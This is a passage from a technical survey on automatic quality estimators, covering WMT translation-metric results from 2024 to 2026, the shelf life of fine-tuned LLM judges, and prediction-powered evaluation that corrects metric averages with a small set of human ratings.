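Developers knew that an estimator trained on old ratings might become unreliable as translation systems improved. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) tested this in *BLEURT*, which presents a metric that compares a translation with a reference. They used ratings from the 2017 campaign, selecting mainly poor translations for training and mainly good ones for testing. As they increased the skew, every metric agreed less with human ratings, since good translations are harder to tell apart. A version of BLEURT without extra pretraining soon fell below BLEU in agreement. The full version, which was first trained on millions of artificially altered Wikipedia sentences, fell below the simple metrics only at the most extreme skew.

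That setting left only about 12% of the 5,344 training examples, so having less data caused part of the fall. The 2024 campaign is a more natural test. There, the BLEURT version trained on ratings from 2015 to 2019 scored 0.686, well above BLEU's 0.589.

Trained metrics had more trouble with a change of subject. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected expert ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. Metrics trained on WMT ratings, which come mostly from other kinds of text such as news, lost much more of their accuracy on biomedical text than metrics that compare strings or use a pretrained network without training on ratings.

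### Trained metrics led in 2024 but not in 2025

WMT measured agreement in the same two ways in both years. At the system level, it used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value, p_h, for one system being better than the other. The same test on the estimator's scores gives p_m. Then

soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average of |p_h − p_m|

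An estimator therefore loses credit for being confident where people were not. Guessing gives about 0.5.

At the segment level, where a segment is now often a whole paragraph, WMT compared translations of the same source:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both consider tied) / all pairs

Small differences in an estimator's scores count as ties, and the program picks the cut-off that gives the estimator its highest accuracy.

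*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reported that trained metrics still worked well on translations by language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different ranking. In the table, "overall" is the average of the two levels. The 2024 figures cover three language pairs, and the 2025 figures cover the 14 of 16 pairs that had references.

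| Metric | Reads a reference | 2024 overall | 2025 overall | 2025 systems | 2025 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX, that year's version | yes | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| MetricX, reference-free | no | 0.714 | 0.602 | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.630 | 0.674 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
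| BERTScore | yes | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| chrF | yes | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | – | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.489 |

YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare word vectors, and chrF counts matching character strings. None of the three was trained on ratings. COMET-22 and CometKiwi were the same models in both years, so their results are the clearest evidence of a change. COMET-22 was 0.058 ahead of YiSi-1 in 2024 and 0.050 behind it in 2025. CometKiwi went from 0.010 ahead of YiSi-1 to 0.169 behind it.

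Prompted language models led at the system level in 2025 but did poorly on segments, probably because their scores are coarse. The prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. On English-to-Czech segments, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was only 0.053. Random scores would have ordered nearly half the pairs correctly, so an accuracy this low means the model gave most translations of a source the same score. Averaging the scores over a whole test set makes such ties matter less. A finer score, such as the probability-weighted average described earlier, might fix much of the problem on segments.

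### Most of the segment-level gap came from one dialect

Lavie and colleagues list several possible reasons for the new ranking. WMT had chosen the texts to be difficult, the segments were long and therefore fewer, and the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than before. They don't settle which reasons are correct, but readers can check some of them using the detailed results.

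Egyptian Arabic is the clearest lead. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead, and raters treated this as a failure. Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if its human score is below 10 out of 100. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each estimator detects such translations. An estimator that flags every translation gets F1 = 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share that is catastrophic. The lowest F1 of any estimator for Egyptian Arabic was 76%, which suggests that about 61% of the translations were catastrophic.

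If nearly all of those translations received the same score, the human raters tied about 37% (0.61²) of all pairs. An estimator could then reach an accuracy of 0.37 by calling every pair a tie. MetricX-25 scored 0.370 and CometKiwi 0.369, so they were no use for comparing translations in this language pair.

At the system level, CometKiwi scored 0.140 and MetricX-25 0.364, where guessing gives about 0.5, so both tended to rank the systems backwards. They presumably gave high scores to good standard Arabic. BERTScore reached 0.866 because it could compare the output with a reference in the right dialect. GPT-4.1 reached 0.868 without a reference. Both GPT-4.1's prompt and MetricX-25's input named the target language, so naming the dialect is not enough if the estimator has not learned to penalise the wrong one.

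Many translations into Bhojpuri had a similar fault, mixing several languages. The next table shows average segment-level accuracy with and without these two languages, calculated from the published results for each language pair.

| Metric | All 14 pairs | Without Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.534 |
| MetricX-25, trained only with references | 0.539 | 0.551 |
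| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| MetricX-25, main version | 0.530 | 0.542 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| CometKiwi | 0.484 | 0.495 |

Without Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, the best version of MetricX-25 moves slightly ahead of YiSi-1. The same change occurs with the second set of human ratings, which WMT collected for the ESA pairs. Against those ratings, YiSi-1 leads 0.570 to 0.551 on all the pairs with references, but trails 0.558 to 0.570 without the two languages.

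So the trained metrics failed mainly where the translation systems made a gross mistake that the metrics had not learned to recognise from old ratings, rather than getting worse everywhere at once. Even so, anyone who used them for Egyptian Arabic would have been badly misled.

CometKiwi did no better than guessing on English-to-Czech segments, scoring 0.497 when guessing would give between 0.47 and 0.50. YiSi-1 and the best MetricX-25 were also weak, at 0.554 and 0.558. All three did much better on Icelandic, where CometKiwi reached 0.651 and YiSi-1 0.721, probably because the translations differed more in quality.

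### Length, rating method and references

Long segments explain less of the 2025 results than one might expect. The 2024 texts were also divided into paragraphs, and trained metrics did well on them. Two 2025 entries designed for long texts had no advantage at the segment level. SEGALE-QE splits a passage into sentences, scores each with a MetricX model and averages the results. Its accuracy was 0.509, below the 0.524 of reference-free MetricX-25. RoBERTa-LS, a COMET model trained on longer passages, did worse than COMET-22 on segments in all three languages it covered. Text difficulty is harder to rule out because nobody has published the same comparison on easy texts from 2025.

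WMT also changed its rating method, from MQM in the 2024 metrics task to ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025. But Japanese-to-Chinese had MQM ratings in both years, and YiSi-1 still beat the best MetricX-25 on that pair in 2025, by 0.503 to 0.490. In MetricX's own tests, training on a different kind of rating also reduced performance on ESA data only slightly. The new method therefore cannot be the main cause. The switch to soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 cannot be the main cause either, because the ranking hardly changed when Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level results with ordinary pairwise accuracy.

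Another possible cause is the way WMT chose texts for human rating. It kept the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This guarantees that the wording varies, which could help metrics that compare wording. Lavie and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Good references clearly helped YiSi-1, which scores translations by comparing them with a reference. In the human evaluation, the reference ranked alone at the top for five language pairs, including Egyptian Arabic and Icelandic, but around the middle for Russian, Chinese and Czech-to-German. YiSi-1's average system-level agreement was 0.163 lower on those three pairs than on the other five. Many of the prompted language models, which saw no reference, did better on the three than on the five.

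Human references also no longer reliably outrank machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human reference ranked first in five of six MQM language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error. The success of simple metrics in 2025 therefore depended on professional translations that were better than the machines', and a developer with a new text usually has no reference translation at all.

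On the two language pairs without references, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.611 over both levels, MetricX-25 0.548 and CometKiwi 0.501. One of these pairs was English to Maasai, where nearly every estimator had a segment-level accuracy of 0.489, which is apparently the share of comparisons that human raters scored as ties. Only a few estimators based on large language models did clearly better, and the best of them, Claude 4, reached 0.555.

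### What a second person could detect

The second annotations also show how well a person does at the same task. They arrived too late for a full comparison of scores, but Lavie and colleagues used them to test detection of catastrophic translations. The figures are F1 scores in percent, and the last row gives the lowest score of any estimator.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
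|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 42 | 13 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| Lowest estimator | 76 | 18 | 7 | 26 | 9 |

In the first three languages, systems often produced the wrong dialect, language or script, and a person noticed this far more reliably than any estimator. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 agreed with the first annotator better than the second annotator did. For Russian, the two annotators hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so the estimators' low scores there are weak evidence of their quality.

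People were also much better than automatic systems at finding the exact location of errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites 2025 results in which the best automatic systems reached a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. At 47%, two people still often mark different words, so an estimator is unlikely to reproduce one person's marks exactly.

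### Metrics that see only the source or only the translation

WMT checks its tests with sentinel metrics, such as the source-only one described earlier. In 2025 the source-only sentinel had a system-level score of 0.509, no better than guessing, so the test passed this check.

The source-only model is also useful for predicting how badly systems will translate a text. WMT used an estimator of this kind to select difficult texts for the 2025 campaign.

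Less reassuringly, access to the source gave CometKiwi no visible advantage over the sentinel that is given only the translation. Like Sum-QE, this sentinel cannot measure accuracy without the source, so it scores only how the translation reads. Yet it scored 0.650 to CometKiwi's 0.640 in 2024, and 0.533 to 0.505 in 2025.

This result does not prove that CometKiwi ignores the source, because the translation-only sentinel also learned from newer ratings, up to 2022, and two models can reach the same score in different ways. Fluent systems tend to be accurate, so fluency predicts accuracy fairly well until a system writes fluent text that is wrong. This happened with Egyptian Arabic, where the sentinel scored 0.241 at the system level. Its best result among the language pairs with references was 0.819, for Icelandic.

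### Systems that developers tune on a metric

Translation developers often use estimators to improve their systems. In quality estimation re-ranking, a system generates several translations and keeps the one an estimator scores highest. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system keeps the candidate a metric rates as most similar to the other candidates. Developers can also use an estimator's score as the reward in training. Like any optimisation against a metric, all three methods select for the metric's mistakes as well as for quality.

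WMT acknowledged this when it published an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the ranking may favour systems that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and that the human ranking will replace it.

Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by comparing metrics with the human ratings twice, first for all the systems and then for only those unlikely to have been tuned on a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The figures show system-level agreement on the 14 pairs with references.

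| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | 0.681 | 0.747 | +0.066 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

The trained metrics had probably overrated the tuned systems. Removing systems also changes the range of quality, but that should have affected YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1 as well, and their results hardly moved. The overrating accounts for most of COMET-22's deficit against YiSi-1, which shrank from 0.082 to 0.019, but for less of its gap to GPT-4.1, which was still 0.070.

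The translation-only sentinel showed a large change even though few developers are likely to have tuned a system on it. Tuning on one trained metric apparently produces text that other trained metrics also overrate, perhaps because they were trained on many of the same ratings. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that switching to a related metric for the final test does not solve the problem. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

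### A different test in 2026

The conference's evaluation task changed again in 2026. According to WMT (2026), it covered 21 language pairs, 11 of them new. People rated the translations with contrastive ESA, which shows them several translations of a text at once. This could make comparisons more consistent. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites earlier evidence that annotators agree more when they mark errors in two translations side by side.

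WMT also changed how it obtained references. People corrected machine translations instead of translating from scratch, or references were generated and selected automatically. Such references keep much of a machine's wording, so chrF and similar metrics may favour the system that produced the draft and others like it. A good result for YiSi-1 or chrF in 2026 would therefore not be a straightforward replication of the 2025 result.

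Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that copes with a new rating method in a sensible way. It prompts GPT-5.4 for a score, and anything above a threshold counts as free of errors. WMT judges these yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of translations correctly labelled error-free and faulty, and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly given each label. Garland and Berger looked for a prompt whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of thresholds, instead of following the usual approach of choosing the prompt and threshold with the highest MCC on the 2025 data. They were willing to accept a slightly lower peak because the MCC would fall less if the new raters turned out stricter or more lenient than the old ones.

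The researchers had human ratings for only two language pairs. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made test data by adding random omissions, additions and punctuation errors to 1,000 of 2,000 segments. They admit that this is no substitute for human ratings, and these random errors are unlikely to resemble a current model's mistakes. They also wrote their paper before WMT released the official results, so it does not show whether the 2025 ranking held.

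## Judges built from large language models, and keeping them current

A developer can turn a large language model into a judge with only a prompt, for example one that asks for a coherence rating from 1 to 5. A prompted judge needs no rated summaries, so it has no old ratings to go out of date. A fine-tuned judge, like Sum-QE, has had further training on rated or labelled examples, and what it learned from them may not hold for newer texts.

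Prompted judges did well at comparing whole systems at WMT 2025, where several metrics trained on old ratings failed. But developers still need human ratings to check whether a prompted judge works well, as Gemma 3's low fluency scores showed. If a company replaces the model behind a prompted judge, all the judge's scores may also shift, making results from different years hard to compare.

### Fine-tuned judges against GPT-4

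In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with four fine-tuned judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters, built on models from 2023. They ran each judge on its own test set, which resembled its training data, and then on unfamiliar ones. In MT-Bench, the judge compares answers in longer conversations. The adversarial part of LLMBar pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, so random guessing scores 50%. In HaluEval, the judge has to detect invented content, including in summaries.

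| Judge | Own test set | GPT-4 on the same set | MT-Bench | LLMBar, adversarial | HaluEval, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 84.2% | 48.7% | 23–47% | – |
| PandaLM | 69.0% | 75.8% | 55.2% | 17–43% | – |
| Auto-J | 53.6% | 56.9% | 51.7% | 21–47% | 53.1% |
| Prometheus | r = 0.86 | r = 0.74 | 53.2% | 17–33% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 66.9% | 64–77% | 72.0% |

The fine-tuned judges were far behind outside their own test sets. On LLMBar they usually picked the better-looking wrong answer, which suggests that they had learned spurious correlates of quality.

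Huang and colleagues describe the judges as strong on familiar data, "even surpassing GPT-4", but only Prometheus clearly did so. GPT-4 had labeled the test set on which Prometheus beat it, so the result shows that Prometheus was good at predicting GPT-4's grades. On the two test sets with human labels, GPT-4 beat the judge trained for them.

The fine-tuned judges also performed poorly when the task changed. Prometheus, which was trained to grade one answer at a time, was right on 25% of JudgeLM's test pairs when the prompt asked it to choose between two answers, and on 54% when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades. Rewording the prompt made little difference to accuracy. Auto-J detected invented content in summaries with 53.1% accuracy when the prompt described that task and 53.5% when it contained Auto-J's usual instructions. A developer therefore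 could not expect to switch such a judge from scoring focus to scoring referential clarity by changing the prompt.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the language models into ordinary classifiers. They tested this by training DeBERTa, a network similar to BERT and about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-weight judge, on the same data. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set and a correlation of 0.84 on Prometheus's, nearly the same as the large judges. It did much worse only on Auto-J's test set, possibly because many of those texts exceeded its input limit. The final version of the paper, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), keeps the conclusion that the fine-tuned judges are classifiers. Such judges resemble Sum-QE with a bigger network, so there is little reason to expect them to transfer better.

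The same study proposes a way to limit the damage. At each step of writing its verdict, a judge assigns a probability p to every possible next token v. Averaged over the T tokens of the verdict, the entropy is

E = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

E is low when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it is unsure. The researchers subtracted the original model's entropy to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, then passed the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised the average over four test sets from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Passing a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so the confidence measure identified many of the cases that JudgeLM was likely to get wrong.

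### Comparisons from 2026

Newer comparisons are less one-sided. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models on four benchmarks. Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, scored 63% on JudgeBench and 84% on RewardBench, while DeepSeek-GRM, a specialised judge with 27 billion, scored 56% and 79%. This comparison is uneven because Llama 3.3 is much larger. The paper's own fine-tuned judge had the best average rank, although it is a fifth the size of the 70-billion-parameter models.

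*FairJudge* (2026) also favours fine-tuning. Its judge agreed with PandaLM's human labels substantially better than general models of similar size. In both papers, the researchers built the winning judge themselves. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) argues instead that most specialised models are too limited to be general-purpose judges, but its experiments include only one well-known specialised model, Prometheus 2.

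A developer can correct a fault in a prompted judge without new training data, but only once someone has noticed the fault. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on three frontier models and seven kinds of bias, such as being swayed by formatting or a confident tone. One adds a warning about the bias to the prompt, and the other has the judge review and revise its own verdict. Both worked better than a separate model fine-tuned to detect bias.

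Fine-tuning can still produce the best judge of a given size for a familiar task, while a large prompted model is the safer choice for an unfamiliar one. Neither the 2024 study nor these comparisons measured how quickly a fine-tuned judge goes out of date.

### A test of shelf life

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from weaker language models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so only the answers change, whereas a leave-one-year-out test on the DUC data changes both the topics and the systems.

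The main data are olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. Each model answered every problem 20 times. The weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one, so it could not rely on recognising which model usually does better.

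They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B), and never trained a judge on its own base model's answers. Each training set had 70,000 examples, with explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. They used three training recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the judge learns to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes explanations with the right verdict more probable relative to ones with the wrong verdict.
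- A combination of the two.

A test pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing gives 25%. Let J_weak and J_strong be judges trained on weak and strong models' answers, and let A_weak and A_strong be their accuracy on new answers of each kind. The main measures are

future-proofing = A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak)

refresh advantage = A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak)

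backward compatibility = A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak)

Future-proofing is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades answers from stronger models. The refresh advantage is the accuracy gained by retraining the judge on such answers. Backward compatibility is the change in accuracy on the old answers after that retraining. The table gives these measures in percentage points, for problems not in the training data.

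| Base model | Training | A_weak(J_weak) | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 30.8 | −3.0 | – | – |
| | SFT | 46.1 | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| | both | 58.5 | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | none | 33.8 | −4.7 | – | – |
| | SFT | 45.9 | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
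| | both | 56.7 | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | none | 40.8 | −2.7 | – | – |
| | SFT | 47.5 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| | both | 71.4 | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine fine-tuned judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and all nine improved with retraining, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest of these changes could be due to chance.

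The average loss was 3.6 points with fine-tuning and 3.5 without, even though the base models had no fine-tuning data to go out of date. Singh and colleagues take the losses as evidence that the judges do not generalise to newer models, but strong models' answers were apparently harder for all the judges, perhaps because their mistakes are more plausible. The future-proofing measure does not separate this difficulty from any failure of transfer, and comparisons of Sum-QE's results across years have the same problem.

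The refresh advantage, which averaged 4.1 points, is better evidence of ageing because it compares two judges on the same answers. Retraining also lowered accuracy on the weak models' answers by 1.1 points on average, so the judges learned something specific to the models whose answers they trained on, and the strong models' answers were not simply better training material.

Outdated judges still beat untrained ones. On the strong models' answers, judges trained on weak models' answers scored 6 to 28 points higher than their own base models. A developer who cannot retrain would therefore do better to keep the outdated judge than to go back to prompting the same small base model. The experiment does not show whether a much larger prompted model would do better.

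New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Accuracy averaged 4.9 points higher on new answers to training problems than on answers to unseen problems, while the untrained models scored about the same on both sets. The judges may have learned the solutions to the training problems, which would make wrong answers easy to spot. An estimator of referential clarity has no solution to memorise, so this gap may be much smaller for summaries.

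### How far the result applies to rated text

The first version of *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covered only mathematics. The final version adds MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, business and psychology. The six judges trained on it lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong models' answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from retraining. The two untrained base models again lost about as much as the fine-tuned judges. How quickly a judge becomes outdated therefore depends on the subject.

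In both datasets the labels come from known answers, not from assessors. The prompt told the judges to ignore style, length and fluency, which are close to what the DUC linguistic questions cover. The experiment also only approximates the passage of time, because the models date from June 2024 to March 2025 and one of the weak ones, Ministral 8B, is newer than one of the strong ones, Qwen2.5 7B. The results make it plausible that an estimator of writing quality also gets worse over time, but the size of the loss could be quite different.

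### Continual training

Continual training takes an existing judge and trains it further on newer examples, instead of starting again from the base model. Singh and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems with DPO. They took the old judges, which had trained for about 2,800 steps on weak models' answers, and trained them for about 1,000 more on strong models' answers. The table compares the accuracy of the updated judges with that of the old judges and of judges trained from scratch on strong models' answers only.

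| Base model | Strong answers: old judge | continual | from scratch | Weak answers: old judge | continual | from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

Continual training helped Llama on the strong models' answers but hardly changed the other two judges. Singh and colleagues write that it largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch, citing values of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points. But these values match the continually trained judges' gains over the old ones. By the paper's formula, training from scratch still beats continual training by 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points.

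They also call continual training a more balanced adaptation, because the gap between a judge's accuracy on answers from weak and strong models shrank for all three judges. For Ministral and Mistral, the gap shrank mostly because accuracy fell on the weak models' answers. More training steps on the new data might have worked better. On these figures, a developer with enough new labels should train from scratch, or on old and new data together, as Google does with MetricX.

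Getting the labels is the harder part. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so labeling 70,000 new examples takes little work. For summaries, assessors must read and rate every new text, and a realistic budget may cover a few hundred. Those are far too few to repeat this kind of training, but enough to measure how wrong the old estimator has become.

### Correcting an estimator with a few new ratings

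Prediction-powered evaluation leaves the estimator as it is and corrects the average it produces. Suppose assessors rate L of a system's summaries, chosen at random, and the estimator scores those and another U summaries. If H is a human rating and F the estimator's score, the estimate of the system's average human rating is

estimate = (average F over the U unrated summaries) + (average of H − F over the L rated summaries)

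Suppose a new system writes 1,000 summaries and assessors rate a random sample of 100. The assessors' average rating is 3.6, while the estimator's average is 4.3 on the same 100 summaries and 4.2 on the other 900. The estimator's scores are therefore 0.7 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5. This is slightly below the assessors' average because the estimator's scores suggest that the sample was slightly better than the rest.

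The estimate is unbiased however badly the estimator transfers. Because the rated summaries are a random sample, the estimator's expected score E[F] is the same in both groups, and it cancels:

E[F] + E[H − F] = E[F] + E[H] − E[F] = E[H]

If the estimator adds a point to every fluent summary, the first term includes that point and the second subtracts it. The proof fails if the rated summaries come from last year's systems, or if the developer picks interesting summaries to rate. It also assumes the assessors' ratings are correct, so any bias they share remains.

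A poor estimator does no harm to the average result, but it makes the result less precise. The variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/U + Var(H − F)/L

The second term matters most because L is small. It shrinks only if the estimator's scores rise and fall with the human ratings. If they are nearly unrelated, H − F varies more than H does, and the developer would do better to ignore the estimator. A weight λ prevents this. It multiplies F in both parts of the estimate, and its best value is

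λ = Cov(H, F) / ((1 + L/U) · Var(F))

With this weight, the share of human ratings saved, compared with using ratings alone at the same precision, is

saving = r² · U/(L + U)

where r is the correlation between H and F on individual summaries. The next table continues the example with 100 rated and 900 unrated summaries, and assumes that ratings and scores both have a standard deviation of 1. Ratings alone would then give a standard error of 0.100.

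| r | Standard error, no weight | Standard error, best weight | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 57.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 22.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 3.6% |

With r = 0.8, the 100 ratings are equivalent to about 236, and with r = 0.2 they are equivalent to about 104. Using an outdated estimator therefore loses most of the saving, but does not make the result wrong.

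Noise in the ratings also limits the saving. If R is the reliability of a single rating, r has an expected ceiling of √R, so the saving cannot be expected to exceed R. For grammar in the *SEAHORSE* data, even a perfect estimator would save only about a third of the ratings.

The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the unweighted version is unbiased for samples of any size. Its variance formula can be used to track how useful a judge remains over time. Suppose that 80% of a system's summaries are faithful to the source, and that a judge accepts 95% of the faithful ones and rejects 60% of the others, so it accepts 84% overall. With 100 human labels and 900 further verdicts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 4.0 for the labels alone. If a newer system makes subtler errors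 and the judge rejects only 30% of its unfaithful summaries, the judge accepts 90%. The corrected estimate still averages 80%, but its standard error rises to 4.2 points, so the unweighted version is now slightly less precise than the labels alone.

### How much annotation translation metrics save

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparisons between translation systems. They replaced H with the difference between two systems' human scores on the same input, and F with the difference between their metric scores. They then ranked metrics by r², averaged over all pairs of systems. When there are many unrated translations, r² is approximately the share of human annotation that using the metric saves.

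| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | CometKiwi's saving and rank | BLEU's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 10.1%, 9th of 31 | 1.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 6.5%, 10th of 30 | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 6.7%, 6th of 31 | 0.5% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 18.6%, 1st of 34 | 0.3% |
| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 9.1%, 5th of 35 | 1.6% |
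| 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 2.5%, 22nd of 25 | 4.3% |

Even the best metric saves less than a fifth of the work. The MetricX version that saved 15.5% for English to German had a system-level correlation of 0.94 with the human scores, but much of that came from averaging. Taking the difference between two systems' scores on the same input also removes any credit for detecting that a text is hard to translate. Across the six datasets, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems.

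CometKiwi fell from first place in one 2023 dataset to 22nd in the 2024 dataset. The language pair and rating method also changed, so CometKiwi's age may not explain the drop, but a developer still cannot assume that last year's saving will recur. GEMBA, a prompted judge, ranked in the middle each time, saving 9.0% and 6.2% in the 2023 datasets and 6.9% in 2024.

GEMBA's results also show the danger of relying on automatic scores alone. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores. These intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Correction with human ratings brought this figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

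The saving depends on r², which discards the sign of r, so it does not measure agreement. A metric that consistently ranks translations backwards could save as much annotation as one that ranks them correctly, because the reversal is visible in the rated sample and λ becomes negative.

With very small samples, the standard test can report false improvements too often because it treats rough estimates of the variances as exact. In simulations with 20 rated inputs and no real difference between the systems, it wrongly reported an improvement in up to 12.3% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. Gao and colleagues also recommend having people rate both systems on the same inputs. For English-to-Russian translation in 2022, using different inputs for each system would have increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 167%.

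Prediction-powered evaluation corrects a system's average, or the difference between two averages, and leaves the scores of individual texts unchanged. It therefore doesn't help a reader who wants a warning about one confusing summary, or a program that picks the best of several candidates. The new ratings can be used to reset the threshold for a warning, as Godbole and Jia did for factuality metrics. But choosing among candidates depends on the order of the scores, and if the estimator puts a new kind of text in the wrong order, only retraining or a different judge will help.
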